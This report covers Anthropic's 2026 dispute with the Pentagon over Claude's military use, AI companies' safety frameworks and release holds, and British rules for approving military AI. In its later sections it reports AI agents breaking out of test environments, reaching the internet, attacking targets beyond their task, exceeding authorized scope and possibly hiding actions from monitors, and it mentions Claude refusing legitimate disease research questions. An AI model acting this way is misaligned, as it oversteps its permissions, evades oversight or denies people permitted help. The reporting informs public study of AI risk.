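When the Pentagon is short of reviewers, the company that trained a model may be the one that objects to a use of it. In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, partly because it thought the models were not reliable enough. The Pentagon rejected both limits, declared the company a supply-chain risk and moved its classified work to other suppliers. The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which draws on both sides' emails, memos and sworn statements.

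### The "any lawful use" clause

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own versions, called Claude Gov, with a looser usage policy than commercial customers get. It allowed uses including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. Officials did not treat these limits as a security problem at the time. They granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

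The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude and had no technical way to block a forbidden use, so it depended on the Pentagon to keep the agreement.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's platform for commercial models. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January memo then required "any lawful use" wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Under such a clause, the military may use a model for anything the law permits, even if the developer thinks the model is unfit for the task. This could include autonomous weapons, which are lawful in principle because Directive 3000.09 sets out a process for approving them. The clause leaves military testing in place, but the developer can no longer refuse a lawful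 use.

Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On February 24 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the government would have to consider Claude both too dangerous to keep using and essential.

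Amodei refused in public on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but wrote that some uses are "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then published a post barring military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The government later conceded that no statute allowed him to do that.

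On March 3 Hegseth signed formal determinations under two procurement laws. The next day Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who was negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that they were "very close" to a deal, but no deal followed. By March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

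### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that the president and Congress have the authority to decide what the armed forces may do because voters elected them, and nobody elected Amodei. If each supplier could add its own prohibitions to the law, the rules for an operation would depend on which company's model a unit happened to use, and they could change whenever the company revised its policy. A company that thinks the law is too permissive can campaign to change it, as any citizen can, or decline the business. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

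Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had "no interest" in the uses Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the limits would not have blocked anything the Pentagon wanted to do in February. But an official who expects to need completely autonomous systems later, a possibility raised in the April targeting doctrine, has a reason to refuse the limit on them now.

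Forces also need to know that a tool will work when they call on it. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to phone the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander whose base is under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a critical vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful uses.

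This is a good argument against granting exceptions by telephone. It is weaker against a fixed prohibition that both sides know before an operation starts, because planners can choose another tool in advance.

The Pentagon can also argue that its own tests cover reliability. Before it approves a new Claude model, its staff and outside cloud companies give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare the answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations. Military testers know the mission, the enemy and the consequences of failure better than a software company. A weapon that used Claude would also go through the further reviews required by Directive 3000.09.

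These tests suit a tool that summarizes reports, but they are much less informative about how a weapon performs under jamming. That requires operational testing, and the office that oversees such testing has lost much of its staff. The government also weakened its own argument in court when its lawyers said that AI models are so opaque that a harmful change in a new version could be hard to detect. If that is right, the same tests might miss accidental faults too. Anthropic has the opposite problem, because it presented the Pentagon's tests as good enough to find tampering, but its usage limits assume that they can't establish that Claude is ready for autonomous warfare. Neither side strictly contradicts itself, since a deliberately hidden fault is harder to find than a frequent error, and tests that are adequate for one use may be inadequate for another.

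### Two different objections

Judge Lin's March ruling blocking the government's actions begins with Anthropic's claim that Claude "is not ready for safe use" for either purpose, according to the text reproduced in *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. Anthropic also argued that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Tests of how the model performs could in principle settle the claim about readiness, but not the argument about values, which concerns what governments should be allowed to do.

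| | Is the model ready? | Should the use be allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Claude cannot yet do this reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be | Amodei's January essay called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses within democracies |
| Surveillance of Americans | Claude might collect more information about people than its user intended | AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address |
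| What could settle it | Trials against a pass mark agreed in advance | Legislation, court rulings and elections |

Suppose the Army wanted Claude to choose targets for the armed drones in the earlier example. The two sides could agree on the terrain, decoys and jamming for a trial, and on the highest acceptable rate of attacks on civilian vehicles. If the drones made 300 independent attack decisions without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it was below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 decisions without an error, which would be expensive but possible, at least in simulation backed by some field trials. Choosing the pass mark would still be a moral and military judgment, but once both sides had accepted it, the trial would show whether Claude was ready.

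A perfect score would not answer the other objection, and for surveillance it might strengthen it. Someone who thinks the government should not track millions of citizens has more to fear from a model that tracks them accurately.

The two objections also call for different contract terms. A limit based on readiness should include a way to lift it, such as a clause that lapses once the model passes a specified trial, whereas a limit based on principle has no such end point. Judge Lin's order describes emails in which the two sides traded contract language and Amodei explained his proposed guardrails, but it mentions no trial whose result both had agreed to accept. Without such a trial, Pentagon officials could dismiss a technical warning as ideology, and Anthropic could present a political position as a technical concern.

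### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. The first, section 3252 of Title 10, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Lin ruled on August 27 that Anthropic did not fit that definition, because openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond.

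Much of Judge Lin's reasoning concerned how thin the government's evidence was. The whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the designation. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government then argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude through ordinary procurement decisions.

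The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which the risk may come from "any person". On September 25 the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation under this law by two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company has no access to the model afterwards. The judges did not require hostile intent. They held that the Pentagon had skipped mandatory steps before the exclusion but that the error was harmless.

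According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. It pointed to evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and accepted the Pentagon's concern that a refusal during an operation could get people killed. Judge Lin had given little weight to what seems to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

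Neither court decided whether Claude was ready for autonomous weapons. The appeals ruling still matters for safety review because it allows the Pentagon to treat a model's trained-in refusals as a security risk. Some refusals are faults, such as declining a legitimate question about disease, but others are precautions, and a developer might train a model to decline tasks it performs badly. A company that does this now has to consider that the Pentagon could cite the precaution as grounds for exclusion. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling could reach other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what agencies want to do.

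On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), expects the full court to rehear the case because it reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

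There was no sign of a decision by early December. Judge Lin's injunction blocks the first designation, but the second remains in force, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its contracts. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael's CNBC interview of November 20, in which he said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He also said Anthropic forbids using its software for battlefield management and weapons development. This description is broader than the two limits in the court record, and he may have been interpreting "lethal autonomous warfare" broadly.

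Other parts of the government have kept working with the company. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was deploying Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities. By December 1, vetted US public-sector security teams could use a newer version on Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

### How a buyer can override a developer's limits

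The Pentagon has several ways to get around a developer's limits, and the easiest apply before anyone signs a contract. Officials can make fast delivery a criterion for choosing a supplier, as the January memo does, which favours companies that spend less time on their own evaluations. They can also insist on the "any lawful use" clause. A company that accepts the clause may still publish warnings about its model, but the Pentagon is free to ignore them.

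Once a contract exists, the buyer can threaten to end it. NSPM-11, the June memorandum, provides for ending contracts with uncooperative vendors over a "pattern of conduct", with exceptions of up to one year. The word "pattern" suggests that one refusal should not be enough. But a developer that finds the same weakness in three successive models, and objects each time, also shows a pattern. Its contract therefore depends largely on whether officials distinguish a warning backed by test results from a refusal to cooperate. An exception gives an agency time to replace a model its staff rely on, and a year is twice as long as the phase-out Trump ordered in February. It also lets the agency keep using a model from a vendor the government has officially judged unsuitable.

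A supply-chain designation goes further than ending a contract because it also affects the supplier's other customers. Mondaq reports that the Pentagon asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products. Before the March injunction, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It prepared that estimate for a lawsuit, but even a much smaller loss would make other developers hesitate to object.

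All of these threats are more credible when the buyer can turn to other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had "many other vendors to choose from", and in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies. The announcement shows that suppliers are available, but it is not evidence that their models are more reliable than Claude or that anyone has tested them for autonomous weapons.

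OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time Trump banned its rival Anthropic, and later published some of the terms. In its July statement of principles, OpenAI says its contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, to "direct autonomous weapons systems" or for high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits seem very similar to those the Pentagon called intolerable in Anthropic's contract.

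There are several possible explanations. The contract may contain qualifications that the summary leaves out, such as a limit that applies only where law or policy already requires human control. The Pentagon may have accepted terms from a cooperative supplier that it would not accept from a public critic. Or OpenAI may have let the Pentagon decide what counts as a violation. Amodei reportedly told his staff in February that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", but he was describing a competitor on a very bad day for his own company. The full clauses would show which explanation is right. The published limits also restrict how a model is used without setting a standard of evidence it must meet before the Pentagon gives it a new task.

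### How much a refusal can hold back

Anthropic's refusal probably kept Claude out of some military uses, though the company had no way to check. The refusal did not stop the Pentagon from trying the same uses with another model, and it did not lead to an additional test or a new rule on when a model is ready. Only a regulator or the buyer can hold back a whole class of products, because a supplier can withhold only its own.

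The refusal caused the Pentagon some trouble. According to the CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites, the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, which suggests Claude was hard to replace quickly. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the migration was nearly complete. Mondaq gives the final deadline as September 30, four weeks after the original 180-day deadline, though Judge Lin's injunction had interrupted the process. Going by these dates, a supplier whose model was already inside classified systems had roughly seven months of leverage. It would have less leverage if the Pentagon ran several models side by side, as its newer contracts are meant to allow.

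Anthropic also had the money to refuse. It listed on the Nasdaq on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A start-up whose only customer is a military would risk going out of business if it said a product wasn't ready.

It is still unclear why the government punished Anthropic. Judge Lin concluded that it was retaliating for the company's public statements, while the appeals court attributed the punishment to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. If Judge Lin is right, a company that raises the same doubts privately might keep its contract and perhaps get its limits too, but if the appeals court is right, silence would not have helped Anthropic. Other companies have probably had similar disagreements and settled them quietly, by giving way or by winning a concession. Those cases would be the best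 evidence on how often a supplier's warning delays a release, but neither side has any reason to publish them.

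## Do AI companies hold back models when their own tests find problems?

Anthropic's two limits restricted one customer's use of models that were already on the market. A company has more power before release, when it can keep a model from everyone. Hegseth's 30-day target starts at public release, so it doesn't limit the time a company spends testing before then, but rivals and investors can make a long test expensive.

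The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out what they will check before releasing a frontier model. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU drew on these frameworks, but the companies often promise more than the law requires, and those additional commitments are voluntary.

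### From threshold to release

The company first chooses a capability that could cause a catastrophe and describes the threshold at which it becomes dangerous. Its researchers then test new models for that capability. If a model reaches the threshold, the company is supposed to have matching safeguards in place before release, and senior staff decide whether they are good enough. For example, a model that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon would need protection against theft and filters that block such requests.

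OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards to OpenAI's leaders, who make the decisions and are overseen by a committee of the board.

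Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, has four thresholds. They cover help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with new kinds, AI that could carry out serious sabotage, and AI that automates research. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that can appoint four of the seven directors.

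Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Under its September 2025 framework, a model that reaches one can go on general release only after a company governance body approves a safety case for it.

None of these thresholds concerns ordinary reliability. A vision model that mistakes buses for troop carriers crosses none of them, so a company can follow its framework and still sell the Army a model unfit for the analyst's tool.

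### When a rival releases first

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder, it can do so only if the overall level of risk does not rise. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also promises to confirm that the risk landscape has really changed and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly.

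The argument for such a clause is sensible. If anyone can already download an unguarded model that helps with cyberattacks, withholding a similar one prevents few attacks, because attackers will use the model they have. In the inequality from the section on incentives, *p* − *q* shrinks while the loss from delay stays the same. But a new model can still add to the danger if it is more capable, cheaper or easier to use than the existing one, and the company that makes this comparison would profit from the release.

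Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in its 2025 framework. The company presents its security measures partly as recommendations to the whole industry, and whether it adopts them itself may depend on what other developers do.

Anthropic's commitments depend on its position in the race. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
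- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their safeguards.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

Suppose Anthropic has a four-month lead and needs six months to make its model safe. Under the first commitment, it would wait about four months and could then release the model with two months of safety work undone. This is much like the race model of Armstrong and colleagues when everyone knows everyone's capability, where the leader does only as much safety work as its lead allows. But companies don't know their rivals' capabilities because unreleased models are kept secret, so Anthropic would rarely have "clear evidence" that it was ahead.

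In the most likely case, several companies have comparable models and at least one has weak safeguards, so neither commitment to delay applies. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it decides whether to do so. If OpenAI then judged Anthropic's safeguards too weak, it could invoke its own clause, and both companies would have lowered their standards while following their rules.

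### What Anthropic gave up in February 2026

Anthropic's original policy was stricter. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. In a footnote, Anthropic added that it "might decide to lower" its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

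Version 3.0 replaced this commitment on February 24, 2026. The company separated its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry standard by itself. Its main reason was a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the careless developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company also blamed the speed of AI development and the lack of federal agreement on regulation.

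The reasons Anthropic gave are enough to explain why it changed the policy. The timing invites suspicion because the new version came out on the day that Hegseth gave the company his ultimatum over military uses of Claude. But the policy concerns catastrophic risk, and Anthropic kept refusing Hegseth's terms after the change.

Those reasons support the exception in the old footnote better than dropping the pledge. Anthropic admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It could have kept its promise to pause and used the exception if a careless rival reached a threshold first. The present text contains no general duty to pause and requires a delay only in the two cases above.

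The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people relied on the old promises, so breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust each other in future. He also thanks Anthropic for saying in advance that it would break them, which deserves some credit because a company that quietly planned to ignore its pledge would have been more dangerous. Version 3.0 added new duties, including regular public Risk Reports. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely because other developers' models pose similar risks, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

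The old thresholds had also become hard to apply, and a rule to pause at a threshold is weak if people can't agree on whether a model has reached it. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for AI research, but wrote that it had relied on judgments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic told US regulators in a filing dated November 2, before its stock market listing, that it might be approaching the threshold for automated research. In the November 10 version, it treated the threshold as already met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), which cites Gizmodo. Playtech lists more monitoring, stronger infrastructure and more intensive testing as the consequences, and mentions no pause. Not pausing is consistent with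 the current policy unless Anthropic has clear evidence of a lead.

### Shorter tests and late documents

The best-known evidence of rushed review is an April 2025 Financial Times report, in which staff and outside testers said that OpenAI now gave them days to evaluate new models, down from months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, and one said that some dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

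Both accounts could be true. A computer can put ten thousand known questions to a model overnight, work that once took people weeks. But automated tests are much less useful for finding a danger that nobody has thought to ask about, the kind the GPT-4 tester described. A few days later, OpenAI wrote the change into its updated framework, which combines automated tests with in-depth reviews, according to The Decoder. Fortune reports that OpenAI also stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation.

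Testing less often can sometimes make the tests better. Anthropic found in 2024 that testing every three months pushed its teams to repeat evaluations when they could have been improving them, so it extended the interval to six months. In the same review, it disclosed that it had finished one round three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. The missing techniques matter much more than the delay, because a company can wrongly clear a model if its tests underestimate what the model can do.

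Companies have also released models before publishing their safety documents. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first model card, a short summary of the tests, about three weeks later. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report and told TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. A late document doesn't prove that the tests were late, since a company can finish testing before release and write up the results afterward. But outsiders can't use the results to challenge a release until they have seen them.

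A company can also avoid breaking a rule by changing it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protections (ASL-3), because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. In 2023 the company had promised to define the fourth level, including tests to give early warning of it, before reaching the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that those tests were still missing. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had superseded the 2023 policy, and that the current policy defined thresholds for the fourth level.

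About a week before that release, Anthropic also narrowed its third-level security standard so that it no longer had to protect the model against sophisticated insiders. It argued that a novice could get dangerous help more easily by tricking the public version of the model than by stealing it. That is probably right about novices, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion because it was about to release its first model that needed the standard.

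The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). It would help to know how many people now do this work and whether they can still delay a release.

### The holds of 2026

The evidence of restraint is nearly all from the second half of 2026. These are the main holds on record:

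| What the company held back | Main reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training that prepares models for deployment | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks in August; the largest planned run until August 28 |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6 Astra | Tests of its hacking ability | 27 days from the public warning to a limited release |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model that reached the internet | 11 days, to October 1 |
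| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of whether it stayed within its authorized scope | At least seven weeks, to November 18 |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Reviewed after Claude models broke into real organizations during tests | Several weeks, as of August 31 |

In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, would reach the Critical level for cyber capability. OpenAI cited both events as reasons for stronger safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI also began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring adds about 20% to computing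 costs. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December.

OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, that Astra was its first Critical model. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing it to a limited set of organizations and planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

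The tests therefore clearly affected who got which version of Astra. Their effect on the release date is harder to judge, because without the original date outsiders can't tell how many of the 27 days OpenAI would have needed anyway. Limiting the dangerous functions to selected users is a reasonable alternative to holding back the whole model, much as interim approval for use in clear weather would have been for the Army's vision model.

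On September 20, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it repaired its systems and had teams of AI agents try to escape from them. The agents found new flaws that let them leave their restricted environments and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said that none of these routes was trivial to exploit without its monitors noticing.

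GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a company withholding a model because of its own tests. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. Since the release had already been planned, this was an actual delay. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, that it was holding the model back and said its stricter requirements slow the pace of releases.

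Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published August 31, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company told Congress in a letter that a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, best explained the incidents, and later walked the letter back. The post also reports that Amodei counts the delay of the Mythos model among the choices that cost the company money. If so, Anthropic also held back a release before these incidents became public.

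### Tests or accidents?

Both of OpenAI's training pauses were at least partly in response to break-outs, and Anthropic paused training after finding break-ins of its own. Tests led directly to the restrictions on Astra and the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra, but the July incident probably also influenced the decision. A model that exceeds its authorized scope looks much more dangerous to a company whose agents have just broken into another company. OpenAI says it has strengthened its alignment requirements since July, so the same test result might not have stopped a release in June.

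This is the reverse of what happened at NASA, where foam strikes that did no obvious harm made managers less worried about foam. An accident raises people's estimate of *p* and, for a while, makes delay easier to justify. NASA also tightened its rules after Challenger, but schedule pressure returned. The companies' stricter standards are only a few months old, so nobody knows whether they will last through a year without an accident.

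The two records are hard to compare because rushed testing becomes public when staff complain to journalists, while most of the holds became public because the companies announced them. Companies have little reason to reveal a test they skipped, and some reason to publicize a pause that makes them look responsible. They may also have held back other models without telling anyone. The 2025 reports don't show that companies always release on schedule, nor do the 2026 holds show that testers now have enough time. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish how many days outside testers had with Astra, to compare with the six months for GPT-4.

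### Who could check the decision

Outside evaluators had some access to models in 2026, but they could not stop a release. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's Astra before release. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, The Next Web reported. OpenAI may have known the results earlier, but the institute did not publish them until September 28, 25 days after customers began to get access to the model.

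The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes by October 22, three weeks after training resumed.

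Anthropic requires an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important, though the trust can also request one. The reviewers get the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so they could finish more than a month after the directors first saw it. The reports come out every three to six months and cover models already on the market. A review can find bad reasoning and influence the next decision, but it will usually come too late to affect the release it examines.

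As an additional safeguard, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, but it doesn't have to get an outside review of that analysis first. According to thezvi, METR questioned the method behind the company's August Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. Amodei (2026) confirms in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, and proposes legislation that would require them.

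Employees are another check. Anthropic must give at least 200 of them the unredacted Risk Report, and it promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports a breach of the policy. But since the stock market listing, its 5,300 employees have held an estimated $232 billion of its shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). If an employee argues for more tests, the delay might now lower the value of her own savings. On the other hand, newly rich employees can more easily afford to resign in protest.

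The seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this power in a fight over whether to hold a model back for a couple of months of extra tests. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, so if such a delay cut the share price by 5%, each would lose over $1 billion on paper.

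## How do other militaries decide that an AI system is ready?

After a company releases a model, the armed force that buys it still has to decide whether to use it in war. Britain publishes detailed rules for that decision, and the European Union leaves it to its member states. Ukraine has rewritten its rules several times while under attack. Outsiders know very little about how China decides, and much of what they know about Israel's process comes from anonymous officers.

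### Britain's approval levels

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, sets out British policy. It covers much more software than US Directive 3000.09, which applies only to weapon systems. JSP 936 also applies to object recognition in surveillance, tools that propose courses of action and language models used in personnel work. Office assistants are exempt if the risk from their output is low. An assistant would lose the exemption if a headquarters began using it to rank targets.

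Each major part of the ministry, such as the Army or the Royal Navy, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that it has a working system for assessing AI. Its board must also send an annual statement, backed by evidence that auditors can check, to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. Every use of AI receives an ethical risk rating that combines impact and likelihood, and the rating determines who must approve it:

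| Remaining risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The organization itself, which may delegate the decision |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the Investment Approvals Committee |
| Severe or critical | The second permanent secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |

"Remaining risk" means the risk if the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". Suppose the armed drone from the earlier example would count as critical without safeguards, because it might attack a bus. The team adds an abort button and a boundary that the drone may not cross, rates the remaining risk as moderate, and keeps the decision inside the Army. That is reasonable if testers have shown that both safeguards work under jamming, but otherwise the team is only assuming that they do. JSP 936 partly guards against this by singling out AI used in physical attacks, or in novel or contentious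 ways, for special attention.

JSP 936 is more specific than the American directive about the evidence teams must produce. Teams must define the conditions in which the AI is meant to work, set performance targets for those conditions, and meet those targets with a level of confidence that matches the danger of failure. They must keep separate data for training, testing and verification. If they buy a civilian robot or drone that contains AI, they must identify how military conditions differ and test how far its performance drops under them. There is no common pass mark, so the risk owner still judges whether the evidence is adequate.

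JSP 936 also requires officials to halt development or deployment if severe harm is occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, and not to resume until they can manage the risk. They must withdraw an operational system that behaves outside its acceptable bounds until someone at the right level has reviewed it. The assurance pillar of the American memorandum NSPM-11 has no such rule.

Projects that can't comply may adapt the requirements after assessing the added risk. In a cover note, the UK Ministry of Defence describes much of the policy as an "ideal end state" because many supporting tools are unfinished. It tells teams that fall short to plan how they will comply. They can therefore defer compliance, and the note sets no deadline.

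### Does JSP 936 work?

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reviewed the first year of JSP 936 and judged implementation to be "at a formative stage". Seventeen organizations had nominated a senior officer. Across the officers' statements, the biggest challenge was finding enough qualified people, a problem the Pentagon's responsible AI office has also had. The review credits JSP 936 with giving teams the confidence to go ahead with AI projects. But it doesn't count the systems that officials approved, delayed or refused, so it can't show whether the approval levels have ever delayed or stopped a system.

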